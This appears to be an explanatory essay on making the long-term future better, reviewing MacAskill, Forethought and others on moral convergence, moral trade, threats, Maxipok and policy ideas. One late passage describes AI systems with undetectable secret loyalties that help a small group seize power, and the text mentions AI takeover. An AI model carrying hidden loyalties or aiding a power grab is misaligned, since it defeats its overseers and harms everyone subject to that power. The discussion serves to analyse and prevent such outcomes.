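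Ordinary people do milder versions of this. Many avoid conversations about how much they ought to give to charity, and others accept that they should give more but don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after countless years of moral reflection, you would think it wrong to favour your partner over a stranger who needs the money more. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. They might see the person they would become after so much reflection as alien, and not want that person's advice.

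Better advisers may not lead people to reconsider their goals. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them only how to achieve the goals they already have. People with access to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could do the same.

### Whether reflection leads to agreement

Moral agreement today may be a poor guide to agreement later. Hedonists and preference-satisfaction theorists both support hospitals, for example, but they will want different things once a society has cured every disease. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to two people who start walking from the same place. The two must still be close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

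In a simple model where each person's views take small random steps in a two-dimensional space, the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 times as much reflection, they would be 100 times as far apart. But this assumes that no view has better arguments than any other. If people felt even a slight pull towards one view, and the pull grew stronger the further they strayed, the distance would eventually stop growing.

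Whether such a pull exists depends partly on whether there are moral facts. Moral realists think that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks about them. If they are right, careful thinkers may come to agree, much as mathematicians do. But the moral truth might be very strange, and the further it is from what people already want, the less likely they are to act on it.

Subjectivists think that what is good depends on a person's attitudes, or on the attitudes they would have after ideal reflection. On this view, people have less trouble caring about what they judge to be good, but they have little reason to expect others to agree. Two people who both became classical utilitarians might still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of minds should have them. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that shared human preferences could settle such questions,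 because the range of possible experiences is so large and humans have had so few of them.

The earlier argument about pooling evidence runs into the same difficulty. Two people converge if they agree about how strongly each argument supports a theory. But suppose one treats the horror most people feel at Huxley's World State as evidence against hedonism, and the other treats it as an evolved prejudice. More reports of horror will make the first person more confident that hedonism is false but won't change the second person's view. Aumann's theorem doesn't help them, because it assumes they started with the same probabilities.

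Some readers replied that they would expect, after reflection, to want other people to get what those people want, which would make agreement less necessary. Moorhouse and MacAskill respond that this expectation may be like a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever, since people could change enormously over such a long period of reflection. The readers' reply still has some force for people who simply value tolerance. They can be glad that their neighbours get what they want without wanting the same things themselves, though they may have to object if a neighbour wants to own conscious beings.

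### Other explanations of moral progress

People will tend to see the past as progress towards their own values, whatever those values are. Forethought illustrates this with a passage by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends standing along a beach at sunset each see the line of sunlight on the water pointing straight at them.

Even if modern values are better, the forces that spread them may not last. One such force is political pressure. Britain pressed many other countries to abolish the slave trade. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that members should stop practising polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies that needed educated workers. If AI makes human labour unnecessary, that advantage could disappear.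 The history of the expanding circle also suggests that many past reforms depended on victims who could campaign for themselves.

The trend is also less uniform than it may look. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, found that views in Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over about 40 years on subjects such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia. Acceptance rose in Europe and the Americas but stayed level or fell in much of Africa and Asia. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the study but say they have not checked it.

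On some views, modern history includes large steps backwards. If American women had kept having at least four children each, as they did until the late 19th century, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian might count the missing lives as an enormous loss, while most people would call smaller families progress because they gave women more freedom. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts of the past 200 years and still disagree about whether the world was getting better.

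### Good outcomes that nobody aims at

A society might also reach a very good future without aiming for it. Adam Smith observed that butchers and bakers feed us because it pays them to, and few of the people who made the world richer were trying to enrich the whole world. If everyone worked out what was best for themselves and pursued it, the combined result might be close to the best possible future.

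The idea that a surviving society would correct its mistakes is most plausible if happiness is all that matters and people can recognise the best experiences by having them. Even then, selfish people would have no reason to create happy strangers, and might create miserable ones to work for them. The best experiences might also require a mind so unlike ours that nobody could have them and remain the same person.

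People also produce some good things while pursuing other goals. Almost any ambitious project requires knowledge, for example, so if knowledge is good in itself, nearly every advanced civilisation will contain something of value. But someone who wants books only for the information in them will own far fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible. If value increases linearly with the amount of a good thing, producing it only as far as it is useful could leave most of its possible value unrealised.

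### Moral trade

People may not need to agree if they can bargain. *Moral trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking that the world is better or that they have done more of what morality requires. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Neither would have made this sacrifice without the trade, but both are pleased with the result.

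Groups that divide up space could gain much more by trading. Suppose that homesteaders and expanders each own half of the Milky Way and half of the other 20 billion galaxies within reach. Each group scores a future from 0 to 100 by its own values. For the homesteaders, who want to live near Earth, the Milky Way is worth 90 points and all the other galaxies together are worth 10. The expanders want as many good lives as possible and value every galaxy equally. Both groups start with 50 points. If the homesteaders swap their distant galaxies for the expanders' half of the Milky Way, the homesteaders end up with 90 points and the expanders with almost exactly 100.

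Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such a bargain might be possible even if the expanders were a small minority. That depends on how little the majority cares about distant galaxies. If the expanders began with 1% of everything, their part of the Milky Way would be worth 0.9 points to the homesteaders, who would give up at most 9% of the distant galaxies for it. Trade could then increase the expanders' share of the distant galaxies from 1% to at most 10%. If the homesteaders cared nothing about distant galaxies, they might give up all of theirs.

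Groups can also use the same resources to satisfy both sets of values. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they could fill their territory with people who are both blissful and wise. If these people were 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible, each group would get 90% of what it wanted, compared with 50% if they split the territory. This works less well when each view requires something very specific. If two sects worship different gods and each wants everyone on every planet to worship that sect's god, they have little to offer each other, although their values look similar to an outsider.

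Trade faces its hardest case when the best moral view is linear and competes with other linear views. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that the share of people who want to do good will be about ten times as large among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 100 were altruistic, altruists would make up about a tenth of those competing for distant galaxies. This could raise the value of the future well above zero but leave it far from mostly great, and it would help only if those altruists had the right moral view.

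Bargains require trust too. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, discusses a trade in which a vegetarian donates to someone's favourite charity if that person stops eating meat. Each has to trust that the other will keep the promise and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway, since otherwise they gain nothing from the deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts easier to enforce, which would help with broken promises. Proving what someone would have done without the deal would be harder.

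### Threats

Someone who knows what other people hate can threaten them with it. Suppose the homesteaders care nothing about suffering, while the expanders think a galaxy full of suffering is 100 times as bad as a galaxy of good lives is good. Before any trade, the homesteaders threaten to fill 1% of all galaxies with suffering unless the expanders hand over their half of the Milky Way and most of their distant galaxies, which would leave the expanders with a tenth of the total.

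| Outcome | Homesteaders' score | Expanders' score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 50 |
| Voluntary trade | 90 | 100 |
| Expanders give in to the threat | 99 | 10 |
| Expanders refuse, and the homesteaders carry out the threat | About 50 | −50 |

The homesteaders gain more from a successful threat than from an honest trade. They would lose only 0.1 points by carrying out the threat, so the expanders have reason to take it seriously. Even if the expanders give in and nobody suffers, they end up much worse off than if the two groups had never met.

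Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar calculation for the whole future. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats and use the rest perfectly. If good and bad things count equally, the future is still worth 98% of the best one. If bad things count 100 times as much, the future is worse than extinction.

The table below gives their judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future on different moral views, if many groups share power and at least some of them come to hold the correct view.

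| Correct moral view | If people carry out a small but meaningful number of threats | If nobody carries out such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on value, bads subtracted from goods first, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, bads subtracted first, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Likely |
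| No upper limit, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely if other groups want incompatible things | Doubtful |
| No upper limit, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Doubtful |

Preventing threats would therefore help on most of these views. But a law against them would have to separate threats from hard bargaining, which existing blackmail laws do imperfectly. The expanders could also promise never to give in, which would remove the motive for threatening them if the homesteaders believed the promise, but lead to the worst result for the expanders if they didn't.

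The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed a cleverer defence called a surrogate goal. The expanders would make themselves care as much about preventing something harmless, such as a platinum sphere of a particular size, as about preventing suffering. Anyone extorting them could then threaten to make the sphere, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. The expanders could still lose resources, and the defence works only if others believe that they care about the sphere. There is little public research on such defences, partly because people worry that writing about threats will encourage them.

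MacAskill has become more optimistic about the future because of the possibility of trade and partial agreement. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to about 10%, then settled on 5–10% after studying the arguments more closely.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have both proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long time deciding what to do with the future, a period they call the long reflection. In *The precipice*, Ord suggests that people could use it to work out which futures are best before taking any step they can't reverse. Everyday life would continue, and people would debate moral questions in public much as they do now, but for longer and with more at stake.

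Delaying the future for a period of reflection would lose very little value on the total view. Bostrom's estimate of the value lost to delay implies that 10,000 years of reflection would be worthwhile if it raised the future's expected value by more than about a thousandth of a percentage point. The greater danger, as with any attempt to keep values open to change, is that somebody might seize permanent power in the meantime.

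Someone would have to prevent this and stop groups from racing to claim other star systems. MacAskill recognises the paradox that a society may have to make some institutions permanent to keep everything else open. Hanson doubts that a government strong enough to hold back change for so long would ever agree to give up control. People raised in a cautious, carefully managed world might also conclude that caution and careful management were the highest values.

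Waiting can also make compromise harder. Forethought points out that people who don't yet know what they will want after reflection may agree to a fair procedure, because any of them could end up in the minority. Once each group has made up its mind, those with more power have less reason to compromise. People are also easier to satisfy while they are relatively poor. The homesteaders might gladly sign away distant galaxies today in return for a comfortable life, but demand much more once they are rich and want galaxies. A society could therefore agree early on rules for sharing power and decide later what to do with its resources.

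### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a procedure that wouldn't require people to wait. A very capable AI system would try to predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act on wishes that most people's improved selves shared, but not on those that conflicted.

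For example, a government in 1890 might have asked such a system to enforce its marriage laws. The system would not have enforced them if it predicted that citizens would reject them after learning more about the people the laws harmed. This protects against some of the dangers of making present values permanent, but the protection depends on whose wishes the system considers. A system that consulted only living humans would protect animals and digital beings only as far as those humans would want to after reflection.

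Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and reducing suffering, objects that the result of any such procedure depends on which arguments and experiences people encounter and in what order. Two people can consider the same two arguments, make no obvious mistake, and still disagree. One who first hears about Parfit's repugnant conclusion may reject the total view and then treat arguments for settling space with suspicion, while one who first hears about the trillions of lives that a galaxy could support may accept the total view and decide that the repugnant conclusion is less repugnant than it sounds.

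Experiments suggest that even experts are prone to such effects. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them. In a 2015 study, philosophers were affected about as much as other academics, and encouraging participants to think about different versions of a case before answering didn't reduce the effect. But the study measured quick judgements about a few cases, so it doesn't show what would happen after years of reflection.

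A designer could respond by running the procedure many times with the arguments in different orders. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that with advanced AI, each person could run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. If 990 runs out of 1,000 reached the same conclusion, the order of the arguments would hardly matter. If 500 supported the total view and 500 rejected it, people would at least know that their choice depended on chance. But someone would still have to decide which starting points and arguments to include. Runs that all began with one country's values might agree with each other and still be weak evidence of what other people would conclude.

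Tomasik's objection is more serious for a subjectivist, who has no standard outside the procedure for judging which result is correct. A realist can treat disagreement between runs as a sign that some went wrong and look for the mistake. On either view, disagreement gives people a reason to compromise before letting an AI system act on one of the answers.

### AI help with moral reasoning

Bostrom has compared the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because both can barely do what they are attempting. If philosophy is this hard for human brains, AI might find arguments that we have missed for thousands of years. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends AI-assisted moral reflection before any major lock-in, and suggests building AI that is better than humans at producing new ethical arguments.

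People already seem willing to take moral advice from AI. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's answers in The Ethicist, his *New York Times* advice column. On average, participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings show that the advice was appealing, but people can find an answer thoughtful just because it is well written or agrees with them.

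Other experiments give reasons for caution. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for and sometimes against. They then showed each of several hundred Americans one of its answers. The answer shifted participants' judgements even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, and most underestimated how much it had influenced them.

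In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that AI models favoured inaction more strongly than people did in moral dilemmas. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may be more consistent. But consistent advice can still be wrong, and a system that gave everyone the same wrong advice could do more harm than one whose mistakes varied.

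AI could help in ways that leave more of the judgement to the user. It could point out that a user's views on two cases conflict, present the best argument for a position the user dislikes, or repeat the arguments in a different order to see whether the user still reaches the same conclusion. This would help most with disagreements that rest on factual errors or faulty logic, because users could often check the corrections themselves.

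People in a surviving society might not be able to check a completely new moral argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A person listening to a superintelligent adviser could be in the priest's position and have to either ignore the argument or take it on trust. If moral knowledge depends on a capacity for feeling that the adviser lacks, even a brilliant argument might leave out what matters most. Consulting advisers from different companies would give some protection, but less than it seems if they had all learned from the same books and websites.

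## What follows for long-term planning

Anyone who wants to help distant generations can try to help civilisation survive, or to make it better if it does. Bostrom recommended the first. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He meant it for people who want to do good without favouring their own country or generation.

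Under Maxipok, a future worth 0.9 counts the same as one worth 0.3, as long as neither is a catastrophe. This would make sense if Dichotomy were true, meaning that likely futures cluster into near-worthless and near-best ones, because then hardly any likely future would be worth 0.3. Bostrom accepted that the concept of existential risk is less useful if there are many plausible futures in between.

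### A world government that makes the future worse

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Maxipok. They use the formula that splits the gain from an action into existential impact and trajectory impact:

$$(P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

As before, $P$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and $K$ is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, each under either the action $x$ or the baseline $b$. If Dichotomy is true, every future without a catastrophe is worth about the same, so no action can change $K$ much. The second term is then close to zero, and the best action is nearly always the one that raises $P$ the most. If an action can change $K$, Maxipok leaves out part of that action's gain or loss.

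MacAskill and Assadi imagine that advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. The world's governments can respond by forming a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. Setting $K_b$ at 1 and ignoring other risks, the gain is

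$$(1 - 0.99) \times 1 + 1 \times (0.95 - 1) = 0.01 - 0.05 = -0.04$$

Maxipok favours forming the world government, even though doing so makes the future worse in expectation. Starting from a less valuable future would shrink both terms equally, so the verdict would not change.

The verdict depends on the danger passing within a century. If terrorists posed a 1% risk of extinction in every century and the world government removed it each time, the risk without that government would add up to about 5.9% over six centuries, more than the 5% loss. A permanent government would presumably offer permanent protection, so the example works best if scientists would soon have found another defence against bioweapons.

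MacAskill and Assadi reject three reasons for believing Dichotomy, which are that surviving societies will converge on the best values, that value has a low upper limit, and that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. They add that if groups with different values divide up space, the total value could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

They also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Someone might give Dichotomy a 50% chance of being true, in which case the future will be worth either 0 or 1, and think that if it is false, any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This person should give a 40% chance to the future being worth between 0.1 and 0.9, and should therefore care about improving futures in that range. The argument would fail if the best futures were far better on the views that support Dichotomy than on the views that don't, but comparing value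 across moral views is as difficult here as it was for common-sense utopia.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false. Bostrom himself called it a rule of thumb at best. Cotton-Barratt thinks the right test is how often it gives good advice compared with the rules people might otherwise have followed.

MacAskill and Assadi restated Maxipok more precisely so that they could test it. In their version, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at preventing existential catastrophe, at least in the decisions that matter most for the long term. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall gain might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. Cotton-Barratt thinks this version is much stronger than the original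 rule, and he isn't sure that Bostrom would have accepted it. He adds that supporting it requires a strong version of Dichotomy, which he finds relatively implausible.

Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker version more plausible. He thinks that most things people could lock in with predictable effects, if they lead away from the best outcomes, would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Such a loss is an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition when she sets the fraction of value lost at 90%, so someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent most harmful lock-ins. The world government, with its 5% loss, would be an exception. He accepts that there are others, such as an equal division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

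His third complaint is that the paper doesn't show that another rule would work better. MacAskill and Assadi suggest avoiding bad lock-in and improving any lock-in that happens. They also recommend working on "grand challenges", which they define as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This definition identifies decisions that matter, such as what rights to give digital beings, but doesn't show which choice is better. Maxipok is easier to follow, and rival countries are more likely to agree on it, because hardly anyone wants the world to end.

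The world government example shows that following Maxipok can be a mistake, but Maxipok may still be a good rule of thumb. A planner can use it for most decisions and still check whether a measure that makes survival more likely would permanently damage whatever survives.

### How much there is to gain

MacAskill argues that there is far more room to improve the quality of the future than humanity's chance of survival. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that if it does, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the chance of survival is 0.8 and the value given survival is 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value given survival from 0.10 to 0.125 would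 do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |

Someone with an easygoing moral view might accept the first row, where the two gains are equal. The extreme ratios come from being confident about survival but pessimistic about what follows.

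The result also depends on where one draws the line between the two kinds of work. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, counts humanity as surviving unless something locks in a future within 0.001 of zero, so a permanent tyranny worth 0.005 counts as survival. On Greaves's definition, with the fraction at 90%, that tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, because it is worth less than a tenth of the expected 0.08. Part of the potential gain in the right-hand columns would therefore come from preventing disasters that people who follow Maxipok already try to prevent.

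The *Supplement* also argues that survival work tends to save the wrong worlds. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 0.10, as in MacAskill's illustration. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. The expected value of what they saved is

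$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.19 = 0.019$$

or about a fifth of the average.

The correlation could also run the other way, so that the worlds at greatest risk would have the best futures if they survived. Competition between companies, scientists and countries has produced much of human progress, but it also makes a dangerous race to build AI more likely. A world under one all-powerful government might be safer but worse, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example.

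### How likely a disappointing future is

Dickens argued in 2020 that disappointing futures matter about as much as existential catastrophes, because they lose a similar amount of value and seem roughly as likely. He had found almost no published estimates of their probability. Ord had given humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. That leaves little probability for futures that avoid catastrophe but disappoint, unless Ord counted them as catastrophes.

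Dickens polled members of a Facebook group for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and got 12 responses.

| Outcome | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity achieves its long-term potential | 19% | 8% | 23% |
| Civilisation survives without becoming a dystopia but never achieves its potential | 39% | 40% | 35% |
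| The long-term future is better than today, but less than 1,000 times better | 41% | 40% | 39% |

Subtracting the first two means from 100% leaves 42% for existential catastrophe, so on average the respondents thought a disappointing future was about as likely as a catastrophe.

The poll is better evidence of how much its 12 respondents disagreed than of how the future will go. On every question, at least one answered 0.1% or less and at least one answered 90% or more. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of a larger group, that group's mean answer for a disappointing future could easily have been anywhere from about 17% to 61%. But they were volunteers from one online community, and most shared Dickens's view of how good the future could be. Some gave very different answers to the second and third questions, which Dickens had intended as two ways of describing a disappointing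 future, so they probably understood the questions differently.

Dickens roughly guessed that there was a 1 in 2 chance of a fairly sudden catastrophe, a 1 in 3 chance of a lasting civilisation that is bad or barely good, a 1 in 6 chance of one that is fairly good but far below its potential, and a 1 in 50 chance of one that achieves its potential. The estimates add up to slightly more than 100% because he didn't want to suggest too much precision. He nevertheless thought there was only a 1 in 3 chance that extra work on disappointing futures would do more good than extra work on existential risk, because he expected disappointing futures to be harder to prevent.

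### Whether anyone can improve the future on purpose

The same doubt came up often during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users voted on whether it is better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. In the comments collected in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), several people thought improving the future was important but doubted that anyone could do it. One thought it was probably more important than preventing extinction, but much less tractable.

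Tremlett also had a moral worry, suspecting that visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would seem bad to him now. Preventing extinction, by contrast, is supported by most moral views. Another participant replied that this worry is self-defeating, because if every generation's values are so unreliable, it is unclear why the future would be worth having. That reply is hasty, because later generations can correct mistakes only if they exist. But some participants thought the future would probably contain more suffering than happiness. If they are right, $K$ is negative, and raising the chance of survival does harm.

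The debate's definition of "we" was also a problem, because two people with the same priorities could have voted on opposite sides. The term meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI takeover that killed every human might not count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt therefore classed most work on AI risk as improving the future, while another participant ignored the definition and voted as if human extinction were what mattered. The forum user jackva objected to the whole exercise, arguing that few projects differ predictably in which of the two goals they serve and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would alienate potential allies.

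Forethought estimates that the shortfall in the quality of the future is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, these figures would make work on the shortfall about 100 times more valuable than work on survival. The *Supplement* concludes only that the two are at least roughly comparable in value, and calls tractability its least certain estimate.

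One reason for thinking the work neglected is that people will pay a great deal to stay alive. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved, so Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills all of them by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has a comparable desire to see distant galaxies put to good use. (Officials use the $10 million figure for choices such as road safety rules, so it is a poor guide to what a country would pay to avoid destruction.)

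The need for broad agreement makes this work harder. Someone who wants to prevent a pandemic can stockpile masks or fund research on germ-killing lamps without first persuading a whole society, but protecting digital beings or dividing up space fairly would require laws and perhaps treaties. People who profit from owning digital workers would oppose these measures.

Forethought's main reason for optimism is that preventing an AI takeover looked similarly hopeless not long ago, when almost no organisations worked on it. Researchers made progress by studying existing AI systems and building a field of experts. They might take the same approach to disputes over asteroid mining, which could set precedents for whole star systems. But the comparison is stronger evidence that a field can grow than that its work will make the future safer.

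### Not knowing which way an action will push

Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean the inability to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. Greaves distinguishes a simple kind from a complex one. In a simple case, such as helping a stranger across the road, the action might lead to the birth of a dictator but might equally well prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out. In a complex case, there are particular reasons to expect good effects and others to expect bad ones, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

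Much long-term planning is of the complex kind. Strengthening democracy, for example, should make permanent dictatorship less likely. But *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that a great deal of value could be lost if the new democracies immediately began to settle space.

The expected value of a reform depends heavily on how likely it is to be an improvement. Suppose the probability of survival is 0.8 and value given survival is 0.1. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.001 to expected value. Now consider a political reform that will change value given survival by 0.01, with a 51% chance of improving it and a 49% chance of making it worse. Its expected gain is 0.8 × (0.51 − 0.49) × 0.01, or 0.00016, about a sixth as much. To do as much good, the reform would need about a 56% chance of being an improvement, and someone who is truly clueless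 about its effects can't justify that or any other particular percentage.

One advantage of preventing extinction is that its main effect is obvious and lasting. Its value is still uncertain, though, because whether survival is good depends on what the survivors do. In Tremlett's thread, one participant wrote that he had no idea which side was right, and another called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view. MacAskill notes that many people who work on preventing astronomical suffering have also concluded that they are clueless.

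In a written symposium during the debate week, one participant worried that the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions would fade unless something locked them in. MacAskill replied that he thought lock-in this century was considerably more likely than extinction, while the other participant's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. If MacAskill is right, more actions will have lasting effects. But mistakes will last too, so this doesn't help a planner who can't tell whether an action will make the future better or worse.

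### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who work on existential risk often overestimate the value of reducing it. In one simple model, humanity faces the same risk $r$ in every century, and each century it survives has a value of $v$. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If existential risk stays at 20% per century and each century we survive has value $v$, the expected value of the future is $4v$, or four centuries' worth. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ adds exactly $fv$. Halving it to 10% therefore adds half a century's worth of value, and eliminating it adds only one century's worth, because the risk returns to 20% in the next century. The gains are astronomical only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Many people who prioritize existential risk expect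 this to happen, but a high risk today is no evidence that it will.

The objection applies just as much to improving the future. Making every later century 5% better would add 0.05 × 4, or a fifth of a century's value. Forethought's comparison leaves out later risks because they reduce the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. Thorstad's model therefore doesn't show which kind is better, though it greatly weakens the case for putting either ahead of helping people today.

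A third option is to reduce the risk in every century. Permanently lowering it from 20% to 10% per century would raise the expected future from four centuries to nine. This would probably require wiser institutions rather than a single technical fix, and MacAskill thinks such work would look more like improving the future than ordinary work on survival.

### Leaving the problem to later generations

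Dickens objects that a disappointing future happens only if the people alive at the time who want something better fail to bring it about. They will know more about their situation than we do, so he finds it odd to expect us to succeed where they fail. He suggests that altruists might do better to save their money and pass it on to those future people.

Saving works only if the cost of influence doesn't rise faster than the savings grow. If investments earn 5% a year and the cost of changing civilisation's course rises by 3% a year, waiting a century multiplies the savers' influence by about 7. If the cost rises by 7% a year, they lose about 85% of their influence. The savings may also buy no influence if somebody locks in a set of institutions before the century is over.

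Advanced AI strengthens the case both for and against planning for the distant future now. If AI systems soon become excellent researchers, a treaty on galaxies drafted today may look amateurish within a few years. Forethought accepts that the value of work on distant problems may have to be discounted by 90% for reasons like this, but thinks the work can still be worthwhile because some opportunities close early. It is most worthwhile where it can keep later generations from inheriting a decision they can't undo, which favours measures that keep choices open.

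### Laws that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists dozens of possible measures, with a warning that many may turn out to be misguided or harmful. One is to make every major new law and treaty expire unless people renew it. The period could be 20 years, or depend on the amount of computation AI systems have done, since a society of fast digital minds might change more in one year than ours does in a century.

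Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that property rights based on the old laws would lapse with them, and that people with something to gain or lose would fight violently over the new laws.

Expiry clauses help only if people are more likely to renew good laws than bad ones. If a good treaty has a 90% chance of renewal every 20 years and a bad one 50%, after a century the good one has a 59% chance of still being in force and the bad one 3%. But renewal may depend on who is powerful when the treaty runs out. A treaty that protects digital beings could lapse just as whole industries come to depend on owning them. A country that expected to pull far ahead in AI could sign a temporary agreement to share power, wait for it to expire, and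 dictate the terms of the next one.

Expiry dates may be safer for permissions, such as the right to own a class of digital beings, than for protections. People can renew a permission that lapses by accident, but if a protection lapses, those it covered may die before anyone restores it.

### Delaying claims on space

A temporary ban on claiming other star systems would give people time to work out a fair way to divide them. Since almost nobody is planning such claims yet, Forethought suggests adding short clauses to ordinary space laws. Companies would have little reason to oppose these clauses while they can't reach other stars. A clause could make any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow journeys there only for science. Other restrictions could take effect automatically once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

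For the same reason, politicians may never take the idea seriously. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* criticised work on space governance as very intractable so far. Companies would also resist changes that affected mining near Earth.

A ban could also do harm. If only careful countries obeyed it, the least careful ones would make the first claims. Enforcing it might take an organisation with weapons and surveillance throughout the solar system, and whoever controlled that organisation could later take the stars for themselves. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds that superintelligent AI might later be able to help people write a much better treaty than the one already in force. An automatic expiry date would help with this last problem, but every country would then know when to have its probes ready.

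### Spreading power over AI

In an analysis that Forethought draws on, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, they might have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a few people might have exclusive access to the best systems for strategy, hacking or weapons design. Proposed safeguards include buying military AI from several suppliers, requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and limiting what even a company's senior executives can do with its models.

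Power could also be spread between countries. Computer chip production depends on firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which gives those countries some influence over whoever leads in AI. They could increase that influence by building more factories and data centres. Alternatively, several countries could develop the most advanced AI together.

Forethought argues that sharing would be in the leader's own interest, since a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. That is true for a country that could easily meet its needs with an 80% share. But a ruler whose ambitions grow in proportion to resources would value the two options equally, and might prefer to gamble if the chance of winning rose to 81%.

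The main danger of spreading power is that more competitors make a race harder to stop. The formula can show how much extra risk would be acceptable. If the chance of survival is 0.8 and the value given survival is 0.1, the expected value is 0.080. If spreading power raised the value given survival to 0.12, it would be worth doing as long as the chance of survival stayed above about 0.67. At 0.76, the expected value would rise to about 0.091, but at 0.6 it would fall to 0.072. Nobody can estimate the effects of spreading power on survival or value nearly that precisely.

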